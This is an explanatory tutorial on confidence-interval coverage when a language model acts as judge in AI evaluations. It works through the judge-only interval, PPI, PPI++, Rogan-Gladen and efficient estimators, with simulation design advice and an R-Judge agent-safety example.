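# Simulation checks of confidence-interval coverage for automated evaluators: weak, biased, clustered and shifted judges

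## What a coverage guarantee means when a model does the grading

Developers of AI systems often want a single number, such as the share of a chatbot's answers that are correct or the share of an agent's runs that end in an unsafe outcome. (An agent is a language model that works through many steps and can use tools.) Human experts can label these answers and runs, but they are slow and expensive. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (Martinon, Merad and Raki, 2026) puts the cost of expert review in medicine, law and finance at several dollars per run, compared with cents for a language model to grade the same run. Many developers therefore let a model do the grading, a practice known as LLM-as-a-judge. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes the usual result, in which developers estimate a failure rate from a small number of expensive labels and a much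 larger number of cheap, noisy verdicts.

A careful evaluator reports such a rate with a confidence interval, a range computed from the data by a method that should capture the true value a stated fraction of the time. The ordinary method treats each of the judge's verdicts as if a human had given it. If the judge and humans differ on average, the interval tends to center on the wrong value. Statistical corrections use human labels to estimate and remove the judge's error, and under certain assumptions they provably restore the stated fraction. Simulation can test whether they still do so with a particular judge and a limited number of human labels.

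### One evaluation and its vocabulary

Martinon and colleagues built GLIDE, an open-source Python library of such corrections, and tried it on R-Judge, a public benchmark of 568 conversations between users and AI agents. Experts had marked each conversation as safe or unsafe. The team asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 for a verdict on each. With unsafe coded as 1, GLIDE's *Case Study* gives a mean human label of 0.5247, a mean verdict of 0.6555 and a correlation of 0.5906 between the two. Only one table of counts fits these figures, and it has 566 conversations rather than 568 because the analysis drops any on which the judge gave no usable verdict.

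| | Judge: unsafe | Judge: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts: unsafe | 274 | 23 | 297 |
| Experts: safe | 97 | 172 | 269 |
| Total | 371 | 195 | 566 |

The judge misses few unsafe conversations but flags many safe ones as unsafe, so its unsafe rate is 13 points too high. A 90% interval from its verdicts alone runs from about 0.62 to 0.69, well above the experts' rate of 0.525. Martinon and colleagues also computed intervals from 100 expert labels without the judge. Those intervals were about two and a half times as wide, and they contained the experts' rate about as often as they should.

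The estimand, which is the quantity the interval is meant to contain, is θ, the mean human label in the population of interest. "Truth" therefore means what the humans would say. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) make this convention explicit in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. They assume that annotators either agree or settle their disagreements by a fixed protocol, and they take the outcome as ground truth. If the experts misjudge what is unsafe, θ includes their errors, and a valid interval for θ does not correct them.

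The calibration set contains the m items with both a human label and a verdict, and the test set contains the n items with only a verdict. For the R-Judge exercise, the GLIDE team hid all but 100 of the expert labels, so m = 100 and n is a little under 500.

Coverage is the share of repeated experiments in which the interval contains the estimand, and the nominal level is the coverage stated for the interval, usually 90% or 95%. An interval undercovers when its true coverage is below that level and overcovers when it is above. Undercoverage is the more serious fault. GLIDE's *Scientific Validation Methodology* counts an interval as valid when its coverage is at least nominal, so intervals that overcover pass, though they are usually wider. Morris, White and Crowther (2019), in *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods*, point out that the original definition required coverage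 to equal the nominal level exactly.

Two rates describe how the judge errs. Sensitivity, q1, is the chance that it returns 1 when the human label is 1. Specificity, q0, is the chance that it returns 0 when the human label is 0. In most evaluations, 1 means "good", so q1 is the chance of accepting a good item and q0 is the chance of rejecting a bad one. In R-Judge, 1 means "unsafe", and the table gives q1 = 274/297, or 0.92, and q0 = 172/269, or 0.64. Youden's J is q1 + q0 − 1, which equals 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that does no better than chance. For this judge, J is 0.56.

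### The judge's expected score

These rates determine what the judge's average verdict converges to. A share θ of the items has human label 1, and the judge returns 1 on a fraction q1 of them. On the remaining share, 1 − θ, it wrongly returns 1 with probability 1 − q0. Adding the two contributions gives the judge's expected score:

p = θq1 + (1 − θ)(1 − q0) = θJ + (1 − q0)

For R-Judge, that is 0.525 × 0.562 + 0.361, which gives the observed 0.655. Lee and colleagues build their method on this equation. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) also builds on it to compare corrections, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) does so to study the corrections' failures.

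The expected score plotted against θ is a straight line with slope J. If an agent's true unsafe rate fell by ten points and the judge's error rates stayed the same, the judged rate would fall by only 5.6 points. At J = 0 the line is flat, so the expected score is the same however good or bad the system is. Lee and colleagues give an extreme case, a judge with q1 = 1 and q0 = 0, which accepts everything and gives every system a score of 100%.

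Subtracting θ from both sides shows the direction of the error:

p − θ = (1 − θ)(1 − q0) − θ(1 − q1)

The first term counts false 1s and the second counts missed 1s. The judge overstates θ when false 1s are more common and understates it when missed 1s are. The two balance at

θ = (1 − q0) / (2 − q0 − q1)

so an imperfect judge overstates every value of θ below that point and understates every value above it. Lee and colleagues use q1 = 0.9 and q0 = 0.7 as their running example, which puts the balance at 0.75. A system that is right half the time then scores 0.60, and one that is right 90% of the time scores 0.84. So the judge flatters weak systems and marks down strong ones, which squeezes a leaderboard from both ends. The R-Judge figures put the balance at 0.82. With those error rates the judge would exaggerate the unsafe rate of almost any agent worth testing.

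Near the balance point, a mediocre judge can look excellent because its mistakes cancel. When Lee and colleagues simulated their example at 21 values of θ with 1,000 verdicts each, the uncorrected 95% interval had near-zero coverage at all but a few values. Chen and colleagues saw the same pattern with real votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between two models' answers. Coverage of the uncorrected 90% interval ranged from almost perfect to 0%, depending on the judge and the pair of models. Good coverage for an uncorrected interval is mostly luck, because it depends on where the unknown θ lies.

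### More verdicts, worse coverage

In their simulations, Martinon and colleagues set the true value at 0.55, the judge's mean at 0.50 and the nominal level at 90%. This five-point bias is small compared with the 13 points in R-Judge. A judge with sensitivity 0.80 and specificity 0.87 would produce it while agreeing with the humans on 83% of items.

The average of n independent verdicts has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 0.5/√n when p = 0.50. A 90% interval reaches 1.645 standard errors to each side of the average. With 100 verdicts the standard error is 0.05, so the bias is exactly one standard error. The interval then contains 0.55 as long as the average lands no more than 0.645 standard errors below its own expected value of 0.50 and no more than 2.645 above it. Under a normal curve that happens about 74% of the time. In general, with b for the bias in standard errors and Φ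 for the cumulative normal distribution,

coverage = Φ(1.645 − b) − Φ(−1.645 − b), where here b = 0.1√n.

| Verdicts (n) | Interval when the average is 0.50 | Bias in standard errors | Coverage of a nominal 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.418 to 0.582 | 1 | 74% |
| 400 | 0.459 to 0.541 | 2 | 36% |
| 900 | 0.473 to 0.527 | 3 | 9% |
| 1,600 | 0.479 to 0.521 | 4 | 0.9% |
| 2,500 | 0.484 to 0.516 | 5 | 0.04% |

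With 2,500 verdicts, the interval contains the true value only if the average is more than three standard errors above its expected value, which happens about four times in 10,000. As n grows, the standard error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, but the bias stays the same. Morris and colleagues say such intervals "zero-in on the wrong value".

This is a problem because verdicts are easy to collect, and people naturally respond to a wide interval by collecting more. Going from 100 verdicts to 2,500 makes the interval five times narrower, so the result looks far more precise. But the interval now almost always misses the true value, whereas with 100 verdicts it missed about one time in four.

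### Why a single evaluation cannot show its own coverage

A reader can't detect this from the data. The interval 0.484 to 0.516 is narrow because the sample is large, and it would be much the same if the judge were perfect and θ were 0.50.

Jerzy Neyman, who proposed confidence intervals, treated coverage as a property of a long sequence of intervals (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016, *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*). Any one interval either contains the true value or does not. The 95% describes how often the method produces intervals that contain the true value over many uses, provided that every assumption behind it holds. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review of 55 studies, found that both students and trained researchers commonly read an interval as a probability statement about the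 true value. Someone who reads the tight interval above in that way will believe there is a 90% chance that θ lies between 0.484 and 0.516, when θ is actually 0.55.

Measuring coverage directly requires knowing θ, and an evaluator who already knew θ would have no reason to run the evaluation. Even with θ known, one interval gives only one hit or miss, which is not enough to estimate a 90% success rate. A larger test set still gives only one interval.

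A simulation avoids both obstacles. The experimenter chooses θ, the judge's error rates and the two sample sizes, then randomly generates human labels and verdicts to match. The interval method receives only the data a real evaluator would have, with human labels for the m calibration items and verdicts alone for the other n. The experimenter records whether the resulting interval contains the chosen θ, then repeats the procedure with fresh random numbers, often a thousand times or more. The share of intervals that contain θ estimates the coverage, with some error because the number of repetitions is finite. GLIDE's validation protocol works this way, and also runs the uncorrected judge-only interval as a case that ought to fail.

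### The theorem and the check

Simulating the corrected intervals is useful even if mathematicians have already proved that they work, because we use proofs and simulations to answer different questions.

Chen and colleagues prove a typical result. They assume that the items are independent draws from one population, that chance alone decides which of them get human labels, and that m and n both grow without limit while their ratio converges. In the limit, the corrected estimates they study follow a normal distribution centred on θ, with a variance that can be estimated from the data, and intervals based on that distribution reach their nominal level. (One of the corrections divides by J, so its proof also requires J to be nonzero.) The result holds for every θ and does not require a good judge. Martinon and colleagues write that a worse judge yields wider intervals, never invalid ones, but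 they also require roughly 50 human labels or more for the intervals that rely on the normal approximation, and labelled and unlabelled items from the same population.

A simulation check gives the coverage at one sample size in one scenario. Morris and colleagues note that simulation can show whether a large-sample approximation is accurate at realistic sample sizes and how a method behaves when its assumptions are wrong.

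The sample-size problem arises even without a judge. Suppose an evaluator labels 20 items by hand, the true failure rate is 5%, and the interval is the textbook one, the observed rate plus or minus a multiple of its estimated standard error. With probability 0.95 to the power 20, or about 36%, none of the 20 items is a failure. The observed rate and its estimated standard error are then both zero, so the interval is the single point 0, which misses the true rate. Coverage therefore cannot exceed 64%, whatever nominal level the evaluator picks. The theorem about that interval still holds, but it describes the limit of infinitely many labels, and 20 are too few for it to help.

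Prediction-powered inference corrects an estimate by subtracting the automated predictor's average error, as measured on the calibration set. The standard theory assumes that the predictor is fixed in advance. *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) tests this assumption in simulations. A fixed predictor kept the nominal 95% coverage even when it was a crude step function that fitted the data badly. Coverage fell when the predictor was fitted to the data without the usual precaution of fitting it on one part of the labels and measuring its error on another. It was about 58% when a tenth of the items had labels, 84% at two tenths and 91% at three tenths. A team that tunes its judge's prompt on the same human labels it later uses for the correction probably has a milder version of this problem.

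The meaning of a failed check therefore depends on whether the simulated data satisfy the theorem's assumptions. If they satisfy all of them, either the sample is too small for the approximation or the code has a bug. If the simulation deliberately breaks an assumption, the shortfall in coverage measures how much coverage depends on that assumption. A pass is evidence only about scenarios like the one simulated, so most of the work is in choosing which scenarios to simulate.

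Four kinds of trouble deserve a scenario of their own:

- A weak judge has J close to zero, and Fiedler notes that the variance of a correction that divides by J grows as 1/J², so slightly wrong estimates of the error rates can throw the result far off.
- A biased judge has a different mean from the humans, possibly by a different amount for each system it grades; in comparisons of successive coding agents, Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, found eight judge-only intervals that declared an upgrade which intervals based on running the software's tests could not establish.
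- Clustered data come in groups of similar items and so hold less information than their number suggests; in *Cluster-Robust Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), intervals that treated frames from the same broadcast as independent contained the truth in only 25% to 54% of repetitions.
- A shifted distribution means that the calibration items no longer represent the test items, as when Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, applied one set of judge error rates to four agents with different habits and saw the average coverage of nominal 95% intervals drop to 1.6%.

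## Choosing the interval to test

A coverage simulation tests a complete procedure, consisting of an estimate, a standard error, and a rule for computing the interval's endpoints from them. The choice of procedure matters because one correction can give an interval nearly twice as wide as another on the same data. The main candidates are the human labels alone, PPI, the Rogan-Gladen estimator, PPI++, and an estimator based on the efficient influence function. For a judge that returns only 0 or 1, they differ mainly in how much weight they put on the judge.

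The same example illustrates all of them. It uses the judge and sample sizes from the simulation by Lee and colleagues (specificity q0 = 0.7, sensitivity q1 = 0.9, m = 200 and n = 1,000) and sets the true rate θ at 0.5, so J = 0.6 and p = 0.6. If every count equals its expected value, the judge accepts 600 of the 1,000 test items and the calibration set looks like this.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
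|---|---|---|---|
| Humans: good | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Humans: bad | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Total | 120 | 80 | 200 |

Most of the estimators can be written using only three averages. H is the mean human label in the calibration set (here 0.5), C is the judge's mean verdict on the same items (0.6), and T is its mean verdict on the test set (0.6).

### Human labels alone

The simplest estimate is H, which does not use the judge. Its variance is θ(1 − θ)/m = 0.25/200 = 0.00125, so its standard error is √0.00125 = 0.035. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 0.069, to each side.

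Every simulation should include the labels-only interval as a control. A correction that cannot improve on it does not justify collecting the judge's verdicts. If the labels-only interval misses its nominal coverage, the cause is either a fault in the simulation or too few labels for the normal approximation, not the judge.

### PPI: subtract the judge's average error

PPI starts from the judge's mean on the test set and subtracts its average error on the calibration set:

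PPI estimate = T − (C − H)

In the example the judge's mean is 0.10 too high on the calibration items, so the estimate is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5.

This removes any constant bias. If a judge that gives numerical grades scores everything five points too high, T and C both rise by five points. The estimate contains only their difference, so the five points cancel exactly in every sample. A judge that returns 0 or 1 can't be wrong by the same amount on every item, but its average error, p − θ, still cancels on average. The expected value of T is p and the expected value of C − H is p − θ, so the expected value of the estimate is θ. This holds for any values of q1 and q0, so there is no need to estimate them.

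The argument requires the judge's average error to be the same in both sets. Choosing the labelled items at random guarantees this in expectation. *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference* points out that survey statisticians already had this method under the name "difference estimator". In that tradition, the random selection of items removes bias.

The variance depends on how often the judge errs:

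Var(PPI) = p(1 − p)/n + [(1 − θ)(1 − q0) + θ(1 − q1) − (p − θ)²]/m

The first term is sampling noise in T. The bracket is the variance of the judge's error on a single item. The judge wrongly accepts 15% of all items and wrongly rejects 5%, so it errs on 20% of them, and subtracting the squared average error, 0.01, leaves 0.19. The whole sum is

0.24/1,000 + 0.19/200 = 0.00024 + 0.00095 = 0.00119

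and the standard error is 0.0345. That is only slightly better than the 0.0354 from the labels alone, which is a poor return on a thousand verdicts.

### Rogan-Gladen: invert the error rates

In 1978 the epidemiologists Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen faced the same problem with screening tests, which also report a disease rate distorted by false positives and false negatives. Their estimator takes the straight line that links θ to the judge's expected score and reads it backwards:

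Rogan-Gladen estimate = (T + q̂0 − 1)/(q̂0 + q̂1 − 1)

The hats mark estimates from the calibration set, here 70/100 and 90/100. The result is (0.6 + 0.7 − 1)/0.6 = 0.5.

Because the line has slope J, going backwards multiplies every error by 1/J. With J = 0.6, a sampling error of one point in T becomes 1.67 points in the estimate, and with J = 0.1 it becomes ten. Errors in q̂0 and q̂1 pass through the same division, after multiplication by 1 − θ and θ. If m0 and m1 are the numbers of bad and good calibration items, the three sources of noise add up to

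Var(Rogan-Gladen) = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²q0(1 − q0)/m0 + θ²q1(1 − q1)/m1]/J²

In the example the bracket is

0.24/1,000 + 0.25 × 0.21/100 + 0.25 × 0.09/100 = 0.00024 + 0.000525 + 0.000225 = 0.00099

Dividing by J² = 0.36 gives 0.00275, so the standard error is 0.052. An evaluator who ignored the judge would have got a standard error of 0.035. Collecting more verdicts would hardly help, because three quarters of the bracket comes from the calibration set. An unlimited test set would reduce the standard error only to 0.046.

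Since this method uses the calibration set only to estimate two error rates, whoever runs the evaluation can choose how many good and how many bad items it contains. Lee and colleagues derive an approximate rule for the split that makes the interval shortest. Here the rule gives 107 bad items and 93 good ones, which lowers the standard error from 0.0524 to 0.0520. The gain is larger when the two error rates are further apart or the judged rate is near 0 or 1.

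### The adjusted Rogan-Gladen interval

Putting estimated rates into the variance formula is risky when some counts are small. Suppose the calibration set has only three good items and the judge accepts all three. Then q̂1 = 1 and the term q̂1(1 − q̂1) is zero, so the interval includes no uncertainty about the sensitivity.

Lee and colleagues therefore use an interval that Lang and Reiczigel published in 2014 for disease prevalence. It adds imaginary observations to each count before computing anything. With z = 1.96 for a 95% interval, the steps are:

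1. Add one correct and one incorrect verdict to each class of calibration items, so that q̃0 = (m0q̂0 + 1)/(m0 + 2) and q̃1 = (m1q̂1 + 1)/(m1 + 2).
2. Add z²/2 acceptances and z²/2 rejections to the test set, so that p̃ = (nT + z²/2)/(n + z²).
3. Compute the Rogan-Gladen estimate θ̃ and its standard error from these adjusted rates and the enlarged sample sizes.
4. Shift the centre by 2z²[θ̃q̃1(1 − q̃1)/(m1 + 2) − (1 − θ̃)q̃0(1 − q̃0)/(m0 + 2)].
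5. Go z standard errors to each side, and cut off anything below 0 or above 1.

If the judge accepts all three good items, step 1 changes the sensitivity from 1 to 4/5, so the variance term is no longer zero. With 100 items in each class, the adjustment has very little effect. The rates become q̃0 = 71/102 = 0.696, q̃1 = 91/102 = 0.892 and p̃ = 0.5996, which give θ̃ = 0.5027 and a standard error of 0.0535. With the shift of −0.0043, the adjusted interval runs from 0.394 to 0.603, compared with 0.397 to 0.603 without the adjustment.

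### PPI++: choose the weight

The PPI estimate can also be written as H + (T − C), that is, the human average plus a correction for the difference between the judge's two means. PPI++ puts a weight λ on the correction:

PPI++ estimate = H + λ(T − C)

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023) introduced the weight λ in *PPI++* because plain PPI can do worse than the labels alone when the predictions are poor. Setting λ = 0 uses only the labels, and λ = 1 gives plain PPI. Any fixed λ gives an unbiased estimate because T and C have the same expected value.

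The Rogan-Gladen estimate is the PPI++ formula with λ = 1/Ĵ, as Fiedler shows. In the calibration set, C = HĴ + 1 − q̂0 holds exactly, because both sides equal the judge's acceptance rate. Solving for H and subtracting it from the Rogan-Gladen estimate leaves (T − C)/Ĵ.

Suppose the calibration set is slightly unlucky, with H = 0.47 and C = 0.57, while T = 0.60. The judge accepts a smaller share of the labelled items than of the others, which suggests that the labelled items are a bit worse than average. Labels only makes no correction and gives 0.47, PPI adds the full three-point gap between C and T to give 0.50, and Rogan-Gladen adds five points to give 0.52. The gap is evidence that the labelled items are worse, but some of it is noise in the verdicts, so adding only part of it works best on average.

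The variance for a given weight shows how large that part should be:

Var(λ) = θ(1 − θ)/m − 2λθ(1 − θ)J/m + λ²p(1 − p)(1/n + 1/m)

In the example this is 0.00125 − 0.0015λ + 0.00144λ², a parabola with its lowest point at

λ* = [n/(n + m)] × [θ(1 − θ)J/(p(1 − p))] = (1,000/1,200) × (0.15/0.24) = 0.833 × 0.625 = 0.52

Humans approve 90 of the 120 items that the judge accepts (0.75) and 10 of the 80 that it rejects (0.125). One factor is the difference between these rates, 0.625, so one extra point in the judge's acceptance rate predicts 0.625 extra points in the human approval rate. The other factor, 0.833, discounts for the noise in T and approaches 1 as the test set grows.

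At λ = 0.52 the variance is 0.00125 − 0.00039 = 0.00086, and the standard error is 0.029. All the candidates now sit on one curve:

| Interval | λ | Variance | Standard error | 95% margin | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0 | 0.00125 | 0.035 | ±0.069 | 200 |
| PPI++ | 0.52 | 0.00086 | 0.029 | ±0.057 | 291 |
| PPI | 1 | 0.00119 | 0.034 | ±0.068 | 210 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 1.67 | 0.00275 | 0.052 | ±0.103 | 91 |

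The effective sample size in the last column is the number of human labels that would give an equally narrow interval without a judge. Under Rogan-Gladen, 200 labels and 1,000 verdicts give an interval as wide as 91 labels would alone.

### What happens as the judge gets worse

The numerator of λ* contains J. As the verdicts lose their connection to the labels, J and λ* both go to zero, and PPI++ reduces to the labels-only estimate. The Rogan-Gladen weight, 1/J, instead grows without bound. The next table keeps the same θ, m and n but sets the judge's sensitivity equal to its specificity.

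| J | λ* | PPI++ standard error | PPI standard error | Rogan-Gladen standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.67 | 0.024 | 0.027 | 0.033 |
| 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.030 | 0.035 | 0.054 |
| 0.2 | 0.17 | 0.035 | 0.047 | 0.190 |
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.035 | 0.050 | 0.386 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.035 | 0.052 | undefined |

At J = 0.1, the Rogan-Gladen interval spans the whole range from 0 to 1 in a typical sample. PPI degrades more gradually, but with a useless judge it still adds noise to the human average. PPI++ never gets worse than 0.035, provided λ is exactly right. If a judge is reliably wrong, J and λ* are both negative and the verdicts become useful again.

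In practice λ* is unknown, so Angelopoulos and colleagues estimate it, using the calibration set for the covariance between labels and verdicts and all the items for the variance of the verdicts. They prove that the interval still reaches its nominal level in large samples with this estimated weight. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) looked at finite samples. With 1,000 unlabelled items, the estimated weight moved steadily toward λ* as labels accumulated, and using it instead of λ* barely changed the power of the tests.

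With few labels, the reported variance tends to be a little too low, because the estimated weight minimizes the variance computed from that same sample.

### The efficient influence function

PPI++ picks the best weight, but a quite different formula might do better. Chen and colleagues use a tool from statistical theory to settle whether one does.

An estimator's influence function describes how far each observation moves the estimate. For example, an item with label Y moves the labels-only average by (Y − θ)/m. In large samples, the error of every estimator in this section is close to an average of such contributions, one per item, so the estimator's variance is the variance of one contribution divided by the number of items. The efficient influence function has the smallest variance that a well-behaved estimator can achieve without extra assumptions.

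To write it down for this problem, let μ(v) be the share of items with verdict v that humans would label 1. In the example, μ(1) = 0.75 and μ(0) = 0.125. The efficient influence function is

μ(v) − θ + (R/π)(Y − μ(v))

where R is 1 for a labelled item and 0 for any other, and π is the labelled share, here 1/6. Every item contributes a translated verdict. A labelled item also contributes the error of that translation, multiplied by six because it stands in for six items.

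The estimator that follows from this replaces each verdict by its translation, averages over all the items, and adds the mean translation error among the labelled ones. With a 0/1 judge that last term is exactly zero, since μ(1) and μ(0) are averages of the same labels. What remains is easy to do by hand. The judge accepts 720 of the 1,200 items and rejects 480, so the estimate is (720 × 0.75 + 480 × 0.125)/1,200 = 0.5. Chen and colleagues give its variance as

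[1/(n + m)] × [θ(1 − θ)/(p(1 − p))] × [θ(1 − θ)J² + (1 + n/m)(θq1(1 − q1) + (1 − θ)q0(1 − q0))]

which in the example is (1/1,200) × (0.25/0.24) × (0.09 + 6 × 0.15) = 0.00086, the same as for PPI++.

The match arises because a binary judge has only two verdicts. PPI++ can only translate verdicts along a straight line, and a straight line can always pass through two points. Chen and colleagues use Bayes' rule to show that the slope of this line, μ(1) − μ(0), equals θ(1 − θ)J/(p(1 − p)), which is the second factor in λ*. So for binary labels, PPI++ with the best weight reaches the floor.

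When a judge gives ratings from 1 to 5, the average human score may not change linearly with the rating. In that case PPI++ remains valid, but its intervals can be wider than necessary. An estimator that learns the average human score for each rating separately gives narrower intervals.

### Which interval is narrowest

Chen and colleagues rank the estimators by their variance in large samples. The efficient estimator, PPI++ with the best weight, and maximum likelihood (which picks the θ, q0 and q1 that make the observed counts most probable) share the smallest variance. PPI has a larger variance, and Rogan-Gladen has the largest.

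Their proof that PPI has lower variance than Rogan-Gladen writes the difference between the two variances as a sum of two terms. The first is clearly not negative. For the second, they rely on an algebraic factorisation that they "verified symbolically" but do not write out. The parabola gives a shorter proof. The slope μ(1) − μ(0) is a difference between two probabilities, so it cannot exceed 1, and the parabola's lowest point, λ*, is therefore below 1. PPI's weight is 1, and Rogan-Gladen's is 1/J, which is larger than 1 for any imperfect judge with positive J. Both weights are to the right of λ*, where variance increases with the weight, so Rogan-Gladen has the higher variance.

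The curve also shows where labels only ranks, which the ordering leaves out. Because a parabola is symmetric, PPI (λ = 1) beats labels only (λ = 0) exactly when λ* is above one half. In the example λ* is 0.52, which explains why PPI gained so little. Rogan-Gladen beats labels only when λ* is above 1/(2J), a much harder condition to meet. For a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity, Lee and colleagues' analysis implies that both must exceed about 0.854, even with θ at 0.5 and unlimited verdicts. When they tested seven current judges using votes from Chatbot Arena, none qualified, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini did qualify on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

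For PPI++ the gain depends only on the sample sizes and on ρ, the correlation between verdicts and labels:

Var(PPI++) = [θ(1 − θ)/m] × [1 − ρ²n/(n + m)]

This formula agrees well with a simulation by Martinon and colleagues, which used 500 labels, 1,000 verdicts and a correlation of 0.9. The formula predicts an effective sample size of 1,087 for that case, and they measured about 1,100 with a related bootstrap method. Even with unlimited verdicts, the effective sample size can be at most m/(1 − ρ²). The R-Judge verdicts had a correlation of 0.59 with the experts, so adding them to 100 expert labels could never raise the effective sample size above about 154.

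On width alone, PPI++ is the interval to use for binary labels, and Rogan-Gladen looks like a poor choice. But Rogan-Gladen's assumptions allow the calibration set to have a different share of good items from the test set. They also allow an evaluator to reuse one calibration set for several systems, if the judge's error rates are the same for all of them.

### From standard error to endpoints

The same estimator can be used with different intervals. The plain interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the estimate. Chen and colleagues build the interval on the log-odds scale, log(θ/(1 − θ)), and convert the endpoints back, which keeps them between 0 and 1. For estimates near 50%, the choice makes no practical difference. But for an estimated failure rate of 2% with a standard error of two percentage points, the plain interval runs from −1.9% to 5.9% and the log-odds interval from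 0.3% to 13%, so only the log-odds interval would contain a true rate of 8%. Fiedler uses the bootstrap, which redraws the calibration and test items many times with replacement and takes the middle 95% of the resulting estimates. When labels are few, simulating one of these methods is weak evidence about the others.

Papers also use the name PPI for slightly different estimators. *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference* averages the predictions over all items, including the labelled ones, which is equivalent to setting λ = n/(n + m). In the example, this weight is 0.83 and the standard error is 0.032 rather than 0.034. The paper also rewrites the variance formula, replacing the variance of the labels with the variance of the predictions plus the variance of the errors. This is correct if each prediction equals the average label of the items that receive it, but raw 0/1 verdicts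 do not have this property. In the example, the sum is 0.24 + 0.19 = 0.43 while the variance of the labels is 0.25, so an interval based on the rewritten formula would be about 7% too wide.

Notation can also cause mistakes, because Angelopoulos and colleagues write n for the number of labelled items, while Chen and colleagues use it for the number of unlabelled ones. A programmer who mixed them up in the formula for λ* would get a weight of 0.10 instead of 0.52. A coverage check would not reveal the mistake, because every weight gives an unbiased estimate. Only the width would change, with a standard error of 0.033 instead of 0.029. Comparing simulated widths with the formulas above, as well as checking coverage, would help catch this kind of mistake.

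### What each interval needs in order to be valid

The standard errors above all assume independent items. The other conditions differ between methods.

PPI and PPI++ need labelled items chosen at random, because their corrections assume that the labelled items represent the rest. If an evaluator labels only the conversations that users complained about, H and C both describe an unusual group. Rogan-Gladen requires only that the labelled good items be typical of good items and the labelled bad items typical of bad ones. The labelled set can contain good and bad items in any proportion.

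The number of labels needed also depends on the method. GLIDE's minimum of about 50 is not enough for Rogan-Gladen if 48 of the 50 items are good, because two bad items give almost no information about specificity. A weak judge requires even more labels, because the estimated J must stay well away from zero.

The last condition rules out a judge tuned on the calibration labels, including one chosen from several candidates because it did well on them. The practical remedy is to use separate labels for tuning and correction. *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference* also offers a variance correction for the flexibility of the fit, but it requires a predictor with a known number of effective parameters, which a hand-tuned prompt does not have. PPI++ and the efficient estimator also fit one or two numbers to the calibration labels, but the effect shrinks quickly as the number of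 labels grows.

The later tests break these conditions one at a time.

| Condition | Labels only | Rogan-Gladen | PPI | PPI++ and the efficient estimator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice of labelled items | Required | Required within the good items and within the bad items | Required | Required |
| Independent items | Required | Required | Required | Required |
| Stable error rates between calibration and test sets | Not needed | Required, and J must not be 0 | The average error must match; random choice ensures this | The sets must match on average in labels and verdicts; random choice ensures this |
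| Enough labels | Several of each label | Several of each label, and more for a weak judge | About 50 or more | About 50 or more, with both verdicts among them |
| Judge not tuned on the calibration set | Not needed | Required | Required | Required |

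## Building the simulation and deciding what counts as a pass

A coverage simulation is easy to program. It is harder to decide how to design the artificial judge, how many repetitions to run and what counts as a pass. Morris and colleagues advise settling these choices on paper first, under five headings abbreviated as ADEMP: aims, data-generating mechanisms, estimands, methods and performance measures.

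The running example again uses the setting from Martinon and colleagues, with θ = 0.55, p = 0.50, a nominal level of 90%, m = 500 and n = 1,000. Each artificial evaluation therefore has 1,500 items.

### The loop

```
choose theta, p, rho, m, n, level and R     # R = number of repetitions
seed the random number generator once

repeat R times:
    save the state of the random number generator
    draw m + n pairs (human label, verdict)
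    pick m items at random and hide the other human labels
    for each method (labels only, judge only, PPI, PPI++, Rogan-Gladen):
        compute estimate, standard error, lower, upper
        hit   = 1 if lower <= theta <= upper, otherwise 0
        width = upper - lower
        store estimate, standard error, hit, width, any error message

for each method:
    coverage = mean of hit
    report coverage, sqrt(coverage * (1 - coverage) / R),
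           mean width, mean estimate - theta, number of errors
```

The hit test checks whether each interval contains 0.55, the population rate. The program also stores the mean of all 1,500 human labels in the current dataset, which usually differs from 0.55 by about one percentage point. Testing against that mean by mistake raises the measured coverage of the labels-only interval from 90% to about 96%, because the estimate uses a third of the same labels and is therefore correlated with the mean.

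White, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *How to check a simulation study*, recommend running the generator once for a very large dataset before analyzing anything. They use 100,000 observations in their example. At that size, the two means and the judge's error rates should all be within about half a point of the intended values. Next they run three repetitions and inspect the output, partly to check that the second and third differ, because code that resets the random seed in the wrong place can produce the same dataset repeatedly.

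Each repetition needs entirely new data. White and colleagues show why with a simulation about missing values, in which they created one full dataset and made every repetition by deleting different values from it. One method gave a standard error of 0.52, but the standard deviation of its estimates across repetitions was only 0.27, because the full dataset never changed. An evaluator who generated 1,500 items once and then redrew only the choice of labelled items would make the same mistake, and the intervals would look wider than necessary.

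The simulation program stores the true q1 and q0, but passing them to the Rogan-Gladen formula tests a method that nobody can use, because in practice those values are unknown. Morris and colleagues list this mistake among their pitfalls.

They also advise running all the methods on the same datasets, so that an unlucky draw affects them all. Suppose two intervals each cover the true value 90% of the time, and on 6% of datasets only one of them does. With 1,000 shared datasets, the difference between their simulated coverages has a standard error of about 0.8 points. With 1,000 separate datasets for each method, the standard error would be 1.3 points.

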